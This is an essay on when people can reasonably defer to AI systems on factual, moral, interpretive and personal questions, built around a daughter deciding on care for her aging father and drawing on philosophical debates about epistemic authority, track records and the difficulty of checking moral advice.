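# When to defer to AI on moral, interpretive and personal questions

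## What it means to defer, and four kinds of question

To defer is to form and keep a belief, or to act, because someone or something else says so, without seeing the reasons for oneself. People often take a doctor's word about a rash or a stranger's word about the way to the station. Most philosophers who write about knowledge think this is reasonable, since nobody can check everything. In the 2020s many people also began to defer to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask these systems for facts, but also whether they were unfair to a colleague, what a text message meant, and whether to leave a job.

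Deference on matters of fact is usually defended on the grounds that someone can check the answers and they are often right. It is harder to say whether a similar defence works for the other kinds of question, and philosophers were puzzling over this before the technology existed. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined an app that would answer moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. He saw nothing wrong with depending on Google Maps, but depending on Google Morals seemed to him a mistake of some kind, even for users who knew its answers were reliable.

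### One family, four questions

A woman works abroad. Her father, who is in his eighties and lives alone, has started to fall, and a care home near his house has a room free. She explains all this to an AI and asks it four things:

- How likely is he to fall again if he stays at home?
- Does she owe him care in his own home?
- He once told her, "don't let me be a burden." What did he mean?
- Should she leave her post and come back to look after him?

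How likely he is to fall is a question of fact. The answer does not depend on what anyone thinks, and the records of other men of his age and health are direct evidence about it. What she owes him is a moral question, about what is right whether or not it suits her.

His remark needs interpreting, as a statute or a poem does. He may have meant that he would rather go into a home than have her give up her work. He may have hoped to hear that he was no burden. Or he may have been thinking of hospital treatment rather than where he would live.

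Whether to leave her job is a personal question, and it can remain unanswered even after she has settled what she owes him. If she owes him good care but not her own presence, she does no wrong by leaving or staying, and a sister in the same position who liked her job less might sensibly choose differently.

### What keeps the belief in place

Suppose the AI's answer to the moral question is that she does not owe her father care at home, and she comes to agree. On Howell's account, whether she has deferred depends on what sustains her belief now, not on what prompted it. The AI might have argued that a duty to see that her father is safe and well looked after is not by itself a duty to keep him in his own house. If she thinks this over and finds it sound, she is not deferring, even though she would never have thought of it alone. She is deferring if the only support she can offer for her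 belief is that the AI said so. A rough test is to imagine that the AI takes its answer back tomorrow. She would still have a reason for her belief if she had made the argument her own, but not if she had deferred.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) illustrates the difference with two examples. When a prominent physicist says that there are more than four phases of matter, most listeners believe it because the physicist seems to know. A friend who advises against buying a certain mountain bike may have no such expertise. But if the friend points out that the bike is for riding five flat, paved miles to work, the buyer can see for himself that it would be slow and uncomfortable.

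Someone who defers relies on the adviser being good, whereas someone who has weighed the reasons can mostly ignore who gave them, since even a liar can give a good argument. Landes and colleagues emphasize this difference because they think language models produce statistically likely text without regard to whether it is true. If they are right, that is a reason against deferring to a model, but not against being persuaded by an argument it produced.

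In practice, the line between being persuaded and deferring is less clear, because a person can follow an argument while taking one of its premises on trust. If the case for the care home includes a claim about how often residents fall, the daughter may see for herself why the claim would matter but have only the AI's word that it is true. She is then persuaded on the moral point but deferring on the facts.

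A person can also defer without changing their mind. Fritz, in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, describes a man who believes, for reasons of his own, that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. He meets a professional ethicist who agrees with him, and is so dazzled by her sophistication that he loses track of his reasons and keeps his belief only because she shares it. Howell goes further and allows deference to oneself, as when a woman with amnesia learns that she used to think abortion was wrong and readopts the view for that reason alone. So the essential feature of deference is that the person lacks a grasp of the reasons, not that someone else influenced them.

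### Belief and action, whole and part

A person can defer to advice without coming to believe it. Howell describes asking his wife which shirt looks best on him and wearing the one she picks, without forming any view about the shirt. He calls this active deference and contrasts it with doxastic deference, in which a person comes to believe what the adviser believes. The daughter might likewise accept the room in the care home because the AI recommended it, and still have no opinion about whether accepting it was right.

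A person's duty to defer can also differ between belief and action. The philosophers Pearlman and Williams argue that when members of a marginalised group testify about their experience of marginalisation, people who do not share it have a duty, other things being equal, to defer to them. They add that a listener who fails to believe the testimony may still have an obligation to act on it.

Researchers who study chatbot use make much the same distinction. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, sort requests by whether they target the user's beliefs ("Was my manager unfair to criticize me?") or the user's actions ("What should my fitness goals be?"). *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people, lists separate warning signs for users who treat an AI's moral verdicts as authoritative and for users who repeatedly ask what to do and follow the answer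 without examining it.

Deference can be total or partial. The daughter who asked about her father's remark might put her own memories aside and adopt the AI's reading, or she might treat that reading as one strong consideration and weigh it against what she remembers of him. Some philosophers reserve the word "deference" for cases in which testimony overrides everything else, but Landes and colleagues use it wherever the adviser's word carries considerable weight. Their usage is more useful for AI advice, since a person who partly relies on a chatbot is still relying on it. It also fits the debate about human experts. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, finds it hard to deny that a genuine expert's word deserves at least significant weight; the contested claim is that a layperson should set her own judgment aside entirely.

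Deference also has a lower limit. Suppose the daughter believes she owes her father care at home, and the AI's answer is that she does not. She could become less confident in her belief, stop having a view, or come to believe the opposite because of the answer. Fritz counts only the last as deference, because only then does one of her beliefs rest on someone else's.

### Experts and authorities

The difference between an expert and an authority is important here, although the words are near synonyms in everyday speech. An expert is better than most people in some field, while an authority is better placed than the particular person asking.

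Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, takes his account of expertise from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a field than most people, and a very substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms. Authority, unlike expertise in this sense, is a relation between two parties, the authority and the person asking. A grandmother who is not an expert in the field can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe. Also, an expert who cannot or will not help someone with what they want to know is not, in Jäger's sense, an authority for them.

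Jäger's own definition requires the adviser to be in a substantially better position than the asker in some field, at some time, with respect to some good such as knowledge or understanding. The adviser must be able and prepared to help because of that position, and the asker must correctly believe that all of these conditions hold.

"Substantially" excludes small differences, so an adviser who is right 80% of the time would not normally count as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. The mention of time allows authority to lapse, as when a previously sensible doctor prescribes 4,000 pills a day. It also makes what a person could have learned irrelevant. Perhaps anyone could master car repair with enough training, but most people have not, and *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* points out that this is enough to make it appropriate for them to defer to a mechanic.

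Philosophers call this kind of authority epistemic. It carries no right to give orders, so the daughter who follows an AI's advice is not obeying anyone. A fire chief has practical authority, which gives her the right to order her crew, though she may have received it because of what she knows about fires.

Some definitions say that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgments, and it is disputable whether any AI system meets both requirements. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) concludes that definitions requiring beliefs are wrong, because some AI systems already seem to do an authority's work, for example in medical diagnosis. On his view, which builds on Jäger's, authority depends on a superior position and reliability. That seems the better way to set up the problem, if only because the alternative would settle by definition whether an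 AI can be an authority.

On this view, the same AI can be an authority for the woman on one question but not on another. It may well be an authority for her on the risk of falls, because it can draw on medical research she has never read. It could interpret her father's remark better than most people could and still be worse placed than she is, because it has never heard him talk.

### How the questions mix

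Real requests seldom contain only one kind of question. If someone types that Dad has had another fall and asks whether to move home, a full answer would have to address all four. The company Anthropic faced this problem when it classified the conversations in which people sought personal guidance from its Claude models, about 6% of those it sampled. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) filed conversations that spanned several domains under the most prominent one. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues' annotators sometimes had to decide which role was dominant in a message that might include several.

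Requests for advice often involve conflicts of value, too. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) examined 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An automatic classifier labeled 92 of them as seeking advice, and 23 of those (25%) as involving a conflict between values central to the request. Because the sample is small and the labels came from a model, the true share could plausibly be about 17% to 35%. Even at the low end, many people who ask for advice would be asking, knowingly or not, for a choice between things they care about.

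Mixed questions can usually be taken apart, at least roughly. The daughter's would divide like this:

| Her question | Facts inside it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Does she owe him care at home? | How often he would fall there and in the care home; what help at home costs | How much a child owes a parent when the cost to her own life is high |
| What did he mean? | When he said it, and what had just happened | Which reading makes best sense of the remark, coming from him |
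| Should she leave her post? | What she would live on; whether she could get similar work later | How much the work matters to her, and what sort of life she wants |

An AI may deserve a great deal of trust on everything in the middle column. Howell sees nothing troubling in relying on others for the facts behind a moral judgment. The questions in the last column are harder. When they are moral, philosophers call deferring on them pure moral deference, which Worsnip describes as deference about whatever moral questions remain once all the descriptive facts are settled. The daughter defers in this way if she takes the AI's word about what she owes her father although it has no more information than she does about falls, costs or care homes.

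Competence on the questions in the middle column does not carry over to those in the last one. In Worsnip's examples, which concern human experts, an economist may know which policies maximise national income without any special insight into whether to maximise it, and knowing how a virus spreads does not make an epidemiologist an expert on how much disruption to a child's schooling is justified to slow it. Similarly, an accurate estimate of the father's risk of falling does not settle how much risk is worth taking so that he can stay in his own home. With a chatbot, the move from estimate to verdict is easy to miss because a single fluent paragraph may contain both. The wording of a question can also hide the need for a verdict. "Is it safe for him to live at home?" has no answer until someone decides how safe is safe enough, even though it sounds like a request for a fact.

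### More capable than the person who asks

Suppose the AI is more capable than the daughter. This is plausible even for moral questions. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* maintains that the best models will almost always give a more sophisticated and sensible answer to a moral problem than most people would, and Landes and colleagues cite a study in which raters judged a model's moral advice better than an expert's. Neither source compares the AI with the daughter, so neither is enough to make it an authority for her. But suppose it is one. Does its greater capability justify deference equally in all four cases?

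Many people who would readily follow the AI's advice about falls would hesitate to defer to it about what they owe their father. If all that matters is being right more often, it is hard to see why the kind of question should make a difference. Howell suspects that the problem with deferring extends beyond morality to judgments of beauty, and Covaci (2019), in a doctoral thesis, also finds something suspicious in deferring to others about what is good for oneself. The hesitation could be a prejudice, like the one people once had against letting a machine land an aeroplane, or it could be a response to something other than how often the AI is right.

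## The case for following whichever adviser is more often right

If an AI is right about falls more often than the daughter is, there is a short argument that she should believe what it tells her and leave her own opinion out of it. Philosophers call it the track-record argument. Lange traces it to Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, and to Linda Zagzebski, who applies it to belief. Spelled out, it goes like this:

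1. The daughter wants to believe what is true about some range of questions.
2. The adviser answers questions of that kind correctly more often than she does.
3. When the two of them agree, it makes no difference whose answer she adopts.
4. So the adviser's advantage must come from the questions on which they disagree, and on those it is right more often than she is.
5. Each time she departs from its answer, then, she is more likely to give up a truth than to gain one, unless she can tell which disagreements are the exceptions.
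6. She will do best, therefore, if she adopts the adviser's answer and does not let her own reasons move her away from it.

These steps are not specific to medicine, so if they are sound, they should apply to any subject in which one party is right more often, including what she owes her father.

The last step is surprising because it rules out the seemingly reasonable compromise of giving the AI's answer a good deal of weight and her own opinion a little. According to Lange's summary of the argument, compromises like this risk making her less accurate. Her opinion can change her final belief only by pulling it away from an answer that is usually better.

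### Ninety against seventy

Suppose the daughter and the AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, about whether various elderly men fell in the year after they left hospital. The AI gets 90 right and she gets 70. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that she is no more likely to be wrong where the AI is wrong than anywhere else. On average the 100 questions then divide like this:

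| | She is right | She is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 63 | 27 |
| The AI is wrong | 7 | 3 |

They disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of them. If she always follows it, she scores 90. If she overrides it on half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets 17 of the 34 right and scores 80.

She loses fewer points if she overrides the AI in only some of their disagreements, but she still loses some. If she overrides a fraction *f* of them at random, her expected score is 90 − 20*f*, so overriding one in five brings it down to 86. The 20 is the gap between their two scores, so it stays the same when their errors are not independent. For instance, if she were wrong on every question that the AI got wrong, they would disagree on only 20 questions, and the AI would be right on all of them. Overriding it on half of those would lower her score to 80.

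People override the AI when they feel sure, which helps if that feeling is reliable. Suppose she knows something the AI does not in six of the 34 disagreements, such as that the man has quietly stopped using his walking frame, and she is right in five of those six. If she overrides the AI on those six and follows it on the rest, she scores 94, which is better than either scores alone. She gains from overriding only if she is right in more than half of the disagreements she picks.

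On a single question, if their errors are independent, her own evidence alone has to make her answer more than 90% likely before it outweighs an adviser who is right 90% of the time. A hunch that deserves 80% confidence is worth acting on when she has no adviser, but she should drop it if this one disagrees. If her evidence warrants 95%, her answer is still about 68% likely to be right after the AI has disagreed, and she should keep it. A general sense that she knows her own father would not usually justify more than 90% confidence, but knowing that he takes a sleeping pill before he climbs the stairs might.

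### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Zagzebski's conclusion is stronger than the advice to go with the AI's answer. She defends preemption, the view that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons rather than be added to them. Preemption helps avoid counting the same thing twice. If the AI has already allowed for the father's age, and the daughter then raises its estimate because he is in his eighties, she has counted his age twice. Preemption also suits people who have no opinion, or whose reasons conflict too much for them to form one.

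Jäger, Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy are among the philosophers who prefer the total evidence view, on which an authority's verdict is one strong reason to weigh with the rest. Lange reports three objections to preemption from this debate. The first is that an authority can be wrong and may have missed something that a layperson knows. Lackey worries about people whose community has taught them to trust a bad authority, because if they have set their own reasons aside, they have little left to help them notice that the authority is bad. Jäger and Dormandy object that a person who replaces good grounds for a belief with the verdict alone may end up with less support for the belief than she started with.

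On the 100 questions, a daughter who weighs all her evidence uses both her opinion and the AI's to judge how likely its answer is to be right, rather than tossing a coin when they differ. When they agree, their answer is right 63 times out of 66, or about 95% of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right 27 times out of 34, or about 79% of the time. The AI's answer is her best choice in both cases, so she adopts it every time and scores 90, the same as she would under preemption.

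Her confidence differs, however. If she has replaced her own reasons entirely and knows only that the AI is right 90% of the time, she will be 90% confident in every case, which is too much when she and the AI disagree and too little when they agree. This can matter in practice, because she might pay for a physiotherapist to visit before deciding if she is 79% confident, but not if she is 95% confident. The track-record argument therefore supports adopting the AI's answer, but not forgetting that her own was different.

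Preemption still has some merit. The 79% figure assumes that her errors and the AI's are independent, and she will seldom know how independent they are. If she disagrees only because she misread evidence that the AI read correctly, her disagreement is no reason to doubt the AI's answer. She may also overrate her own judgment. A person who thinks she is right 95% of the time, but is really right 70% of the time, would do better by always following the AI than by calculating carefully from the 95% figure.

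### Lange's conditions

Lange thinks all three complaints about preemption are more serious when the authority is an AI, although he sees why preemption is tempting there. Some systems with a narrow task make fewer errors than human experts and never get tired. But a system with an excellent record can seem infallible, so users may assume it has already taken into account whatever they know. It may also shape what they read and see, and it doesn't show the signs that help people spot a bad expert, such as hesitation or incoherence. An opaque system may also give no reasons. If a doctor adopts its diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan mattered, and stops reasoning about the case herself, she has no medical reasons for the diagnosis.

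These points fit an image classifier better than a chatbot. A chatbot will explain itself and often hedges, so the user has some reasons to look at, although they may not be what produced the answer. But the first worry may be more serious for chatbots. If the daughter types three sentences about her father, the AI has only those sentences to go on, yet a long and fluent reply can leave the impression that it took everything into account.

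Lange's own proposal is that users should defer by default to an AI that qualifies as an authority, and should withhold or revisit their deference in four situations:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the field for which the AI has a validated record.
- **Reliability undermining:** there is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees with it.
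- **Novel evidence:** the user has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but it is unclear how much it differs from preemption. Suppose that none of the four situations holds. The question about falls is well inside the AI's field, nobody has found a bias, no comparable authority disagrees, and the daughter has told the AI everything she knows, but she still thinks it is wrong. She should defer under both Lange's rule and Zagzebski's.

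A defender of preemption could also accept most of the list. Domain mismatch and evidence of bias are reasons to doubt that the AI is an authority on the question, and preemption applies only to authorities. Preemption also does not settle which of two equally good authorities to follow when they conflict. Even for novel evidence, the remaining item, a defender could say that an authority's verdict replaces only the reasons the authority considered.

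Two differences remain. The first concerns the user's confidence. Lange defines the AI's output as a reason that contributes to her belief alongside her own reasons, which ought to let her be less sure when she disagrees. His rule does not use this, since it tells her only whether to defer. The second is that she must keep her own reasons in mind, because without them she could not notice that she knows something the AI does not, and so could not apply the fourth condition. In practice, Lange's view implies that people should adopt the AI's verdict in ordinary cases while maintaining their own understanding of the question. He thinks this would also help doctors, lawyers and engineers keep the skills they need to catch an AI's mistakes.

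With an AI, it is also easy to supply the novel evidence and ask again, as Lange himself suggests. If the AI still predicts that her father will not fall after the daughter mentions the walking frame, she can no longer object that it failed to consider the frame. The condition would then apply only to what she cannot put into words, such as how he has sounded on the phone lately. By the arithmetic above, even evidence that is new to the AI justifies overriding it only when that evidence is strong.

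Lange doubts that many existing systems qualify. They would need sustained accuracy in their field, continual checks on that accuracy, and a way for users to tell when one of the four situations has arisen. He thinks medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical trials come close. Since he wrote, AI has built up impressive records in some other fields.

### Where the answers come in

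Forecasting suits the track-record argument well because each question has a date by which everyone finds out who was right. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a regular online forecasting tournament, for the first time in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

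Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals scored an average of 0.26 points per question higher, but this difference is too small, given the variation between questions, to be evidence that they were better (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in the spring of 2026.

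A tie between the bots and the professionals gives the professionals no reason to defer. Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, and it would be odd to tell those four to drop their own forecasts. But most people predict worse than professionals do, so an adviser who can match the professionals will usually be a better guide for them than their own judgment.

The adviser does have to be the right AI. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, so combining the best bots with the rest lowered the score considerably. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that the leading forecasters are usually specialised systems built by startups, and puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

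He also thinks it is an open question how far the success extends to less standard questions, such as what would happen to the stock market if a certain party won an election. The daughter's question about falls has the same form, since she wants to know how likely her father is to fall if he stays at home and how likely if he moves. He will do only one of these, so no one will see what would have happened under the other. An AI's good record on ordinary forecasts is some reason to trust its answer here, but Lange's worry about domain mismatch applies.

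Theoretical physics is an even clearer case, because anyone with the skill can redo a calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from leading researchers. Each had a definite answer that was hard to guess and not known to be publicly available. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and specialists in neighbouring areas much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 without human hints, for under $3 each on average. Without web search it solved 46.

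Astra's score looked lower at first because the graders had marked several more of its answers wrong for not matching the experts' solutions. When Chandra and colleagues rechecked those solutions with the experts, they found subtle errors. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answers proved right in every case. If the graders had assumed that an expert's answer must be correct, they would have counted these right answers as wrong.

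The argument is about as strong here as it gets. In these disagreements it was usually better to follow the AI, as in the 34 disagreements in the example. The experts could check this by going back through their own working and finding the step where it went wrong, which made the AI's record worth believing. But rechecking disagreements will not reveal a mistake that the expert and the AI both made, like the three questions in 100 that the daughter and her adviser both got wrong.

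The physics result also covers only one part of a physicist's work. The problems were well posed, so someone had already decided what to calculate, and each system attempted them only once. Chandra and colleagues found that current systems lack a physicist's sense of which problems are interesting, and the researchers do not think that anyone can yet hand over a major problem and wait for the solution. The systems also differed a great deal. Under the same conditions, Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems and GLM 5.3, a model released for anyone to run, solved 21. On one problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, GLM and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both used formulas from a published paper that hold only in five dimensions. Some of the weaker systems' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert but very hard for a layperson to spot.

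### Whether an AI can be an authority at all

Some philosophers would accept all of these scores and still deny that an AI can be an expert or an authority. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) hold that expertise requires understanding, along with intellectual abilities that AI systems do not display. They start from virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the abilities and character of the person who has it. On their account, a person who has properly made an AI part of her own thinking can form a hybrid with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. A radiologist and the imaging system she uses skilfully might form such a hybrid.

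This may be right about the word "expert", but it weakens the track-record argument less than it seems to. No human partner guided Astra through the physics problems. Even if it understood nothing, it got 49 of them right, so someone who wanted the answers would have had good reason to use it. The hybrid proposal also doesn't help the daughter much, because it is hard to see what she adds to the partnership if she cannot assess what the AI tells her about falls.

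Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, object on different grounds. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an action, one that commits the speaker to defending the claim with reasons, accepting what follows from it and acting accordingly. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire has not really made that claim, because the child has no idea that a fire is a reason to run.

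Sparrow and Flenady add the premise that a machine cannot be morally responsible for what it does, which they think nearly everyone in AI ethics accepts. Nobody can punish a machine, and it cannot feel remorse. They conclude that a machine cannot stand behind its words, and so cannot give testimony, and that its output is worthless as evidence unless a human vouches for it.

The natural reply is that instruments justify beliefs all the time. A thermometer asserts nothing and takes no responsibility, but it would be strange to look at a good one and still have no view about the temperature. Sparrow and Flenady accept much of this. In another of Brandom's examples, a parrot is trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. They allow that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together. They also allow that someone can watch a machine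 over time, conclude that it tracks the facts, and form beliefs on that basis, but they hold that the responsibility for doing so is hers.

So they and the defender of instruments are closer than they first appear, since both would let the daughter rely on a well-tested system about falls. But if she repeats its estimate to the care home and someone challenges it, "the AI said so" may help to excuse her without showing that the estimate is right. To show that, she would have to explain why the system deserves to be believed. If the estimate had come from a human doctor, she could at least refer the challenger to the doctor.

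A related dispute is about vocabulary. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, explains that on most accounts testimony requires an intention to communicate, which current AI systems probably lack. The philosopher Rico Hauswald responds by revising the concept of an epistemic authority to include them, pointing out that people already defer to things that have no beliefs or do not testify. Bell would rather keep the existing concepts and treat an AI as if it were a human testifier, much as a scientist uses a model, while watching for ways the two differ. Under either approach, the daughter still has to work out when she can rely on the answer.

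The drawback of the instrument reply is that if an AI justifies belief in the way an instrument does, it does so only where somebody has tested it. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's word is a reason to believe something before the listener has any evidence that the speaker is reliable. Some think it is, and that this explains why it seems reasonable to take a stranger's directions to the station. Hardly anyone would say the same of an instrument. A thermometer that nobody had ever checked would not justify a belief about the temperature, however precise its display.

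### What has to be true for the argument to work

The 90 and the 70 in the example are scores from comparing two sets of answers with a list of which men had fallen.

One adviser can be right more often than another only on questions that have right answers. The problems in physics and forecasting had right answers that were the same for everyone who asked. The daughter's father may not have meant any one definite thing by his remark, and the right decision about her job may be different from the right decision for a sister in the same position. People disagree about whether moral questions have right answers. If moral questions have none, an AI cannot be right about them more often than she is.

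A person deciding whether to defer must also know how the adviser has done on questions of the relevant kind. An AI might be right 90% of the time about what children owe their parents, but this gives the daughter no reason to follow it unless she has some evidence of it. Astra's 49 correct calculations are not evidence of this, so if the daughter could not check its answers about what children owe their parents, she would need some other way to judge its reliability.

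Finally, the argument works only if all she wants is to be right as often as possible. Even on matters of fact this is doubtful, because some errors are worse than others. Suppose the AI's ten errors were all falls it failed to predict, and her 30 were all false alarms. If one missed fall does as much harm as ten false alarms, her errors did less than a third as much harm as the AI's, although she was wrong three times as often. An AI that gave probabilities would partly solve this problem, since she could decide how much risk was too much. But on the question of what she owes her father, she may also want to understand the answer, and following an adviser who is right 90% of the time does not give her that understanding.

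## How to tell whether an adviser is reliable when its answers cannot be checked

Anyone can check a year later which men fell, but waiting won't settle what the daughter owes her father.

People have a milder form of this problem whenever two experts disagree about something they cannot judge for themselves. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered how a layperson could reasonably prefer one of them without becoming an expert too. He listed five kinds of evidence:

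- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's
- how many other experts agree with each
- what other experts think of each one's competence, including credentials such as degrees
- signs that an expert is biased or has an interest in the answer
- each expert's track record

### Goldman's list and an AI's moral advice

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best of the five kinds of evidence, although it is not obvious how a layperson could check an expert's past answers. His solution is that anyone may later be able to assess a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can tell that a repair worked.

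Moral questions seldom become easy in this way. If the father moves into the care home, the daughter will learn whether he falls or is lonely there, but she may still wonder whether she did right by him. A wrong act can turn out well for the people involved, so an improvement in both their lives would at most suggest that she chose rightly. And if he ends up safer but less free, she will need to make a moral judgment to say whether his life improved at all.

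Arguments are more useful, because a layperson can sometimes see for herself that the premises are true and support the conclusion. This probably happens more often in ethics than in astronomy, since many moral premises take no special training to assess. But if the AI convinces the daughter in this way, she is not deferring to it. Goldman suggests that when she cannot follow an argument, she could still notice that only one of two experts has an answer to every objection, and infer that this expert knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without it. A chatbot can also do this, and it can reply fluently to almost any objection, even a correct one.

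Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they are not independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own belief, no matter how many of them there are. In general, once one adviser has endorsed a claim, a second adviser's agreement is further evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

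Suppose one chatbot's answer leaves the daughter 75% confident, or odds of 3 to 1, that she does not owe her father care at home. If a second chatbot would agree with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong, its agreement triples the odds to 9 to 1, and she can be 90% confident. If it would agree 90% of the time either way, she should stay at 75%. Companies train their chatbots on much of the same text and refine them in similar ways, so she should not assume that a second chatbot's opinion adds much evidence.

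Credentials have a similar weakness because, as Goldman points out, they ultimately record agreement with whoever awarded them. No recognised body awards them to AI systems for moral advice, so the nearest equivalent is a benchmark score.

Evidence of bias carries over best, since a layperson can use it without knowing the subject. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The company behind a chatbot has a reason to prefer advice that pleases users, because it wants them to come back. But evidence of this kind can only count against an adviser, since an AI whose maker had nothing to gain could still be bad at ethics.

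### McGrath's problem

Howell presents the difficulty with moral track records as a dilemma. To find out how often the AI is right about what children owe their parents, the daughter has to know the right answers to some questions of that kind. She cannot check its record without knowing them, but if she does know them, she seems not to need its help. Howell credits the argument to the philosophers Julia Driver, who hinted at it, and Sarah McGrath, who developed it in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009).

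McGrath argued in 2008 that morality lacks an independent check, meaning a way to find out whether an answer was right without relying on the adviser who gave it. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, quotes her requirement that the check be "not itself subject to significant controversy". McGrath accepts that some people may be much better than others at answering moral questions, but argues that nobody can currently identify them, including the experts themselves. She does not think a career in moral philosophy is a good credential, because philosophers have examined moral questions thoroughly without coming to agree.

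Howell replies that the daughter may be a good judge of some moral questions but not of others. She could check the AI on the ones she can judge, then rely on it for the rest.

Testing an AI adviser on questions the user can already judge works only if a bad adviser would get some of them wrong. Suppose she asks it fifty questions with clear answers, such as whether she may sell her father's watch without asking him, and it gets all fifty right. An AI with real moral insight would do this, but so would one that had merely absorbed what most people say and did no better than chance on hard questions. The result therefore gives her no reason to think she has the first kind. With a person, it is more reasonable to expect good judgment in easy cases to carry over to hard ones, because someone who handles small conflicts fairly is probably using abilities that large ones also require. It is much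 less clear that an AI's abilities are connected in this way.

A better test would use questions that the daughter finds hard at first but can judge once she has seen a good answer. Over several months, the AI might repeatedly point out something she had missed, such as that her brother never agreed to the arrangement she blames him for breaking, and each time she might see that it mattered. That record would give her some reason to trust the AI on a question where she could not see the point herself. But the physicists could check Astra's answers against their own calculations, whereas she has only her sense that the AI made a good point. A persuasive adviser could give her that sense without being right.

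Howell also observes that people rarely establish a source's reliability before they believe it, and that nobody would know anything if knowledge always required this. But this is a weaker reason to believe an untested AI if AIs are like thermometers, which justify belief only once somebody has tested them.

His remaining reply is that people can learn from others that a source is reliable. Most people trust scientists because of where they work and publish, and they take the quality of those universities and journals on trust. The daughter could likewise take a researcher's word that an AI gives good moral advice. But someone in the chain has to have checked, as astronomers did by looking at the sky. Researchers can't check moral advice by observation in the same way, so it matters a great deal how they did assess it.

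### Scores and ratings

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them (75%), researchers compared a model's judgments with reference answers from sources as different as crowdsourced volunteers and medical experts. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there may be no single correct answer to compare with. Researchers assessed whether a verdict fell within the range of reasonable ones in only 10 of the papers.

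Even where a right answer exists, a high score of this kind shows that the AI agrees with whoever wrote the answer key. If an AI always matched a crowd's majority, the daughter would have no more reason to follow it than to follow the crowd. An AI with better judgment than the crowd would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with the majority.

The tests are also easier than her situation in one respect, because almost all of them give the model facts already selected for their moral relevance. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper that gave models a raw stream of information and left them to work out what mattered, and only three that tested whether a model could tell when it needed to know more. The daughter's three sentences about her father might not mention that nobody has asked him what he wants. A good adviser would ask whether anyone had, but few researchers have tested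 whether an AI would.

Other researchers ask people what they think of the advice. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people rated a language model's moral advice above an expert ethicist's. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) describes this as a finding about "perceived moral expertise". Such ratings measure how good the advice seems to people, which may differ from how good it is. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from Garcia and colleagues (2024), whose human evaluators preferred AI moral judgments to human ones but were only modestly better than chance at telling them apart.

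Ratings like these don't show that advice is right unless the raters can recognise right advice, and McGrath's problem applies to the raters as much as to the daughter. Raters would presumably notice if a model often gave cruel or stupid advice, so the ratings have some value. But when two thoughtful answers to a hard question conflict, the ratings may mostly reflect which one sounds better.

A third approach is to examine a model's reasoning. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) did this with popular open models, which anyone can download. The models varied considerably and had particular trouble with abductive reasoning, or finding the hypothesis that best fits a case.

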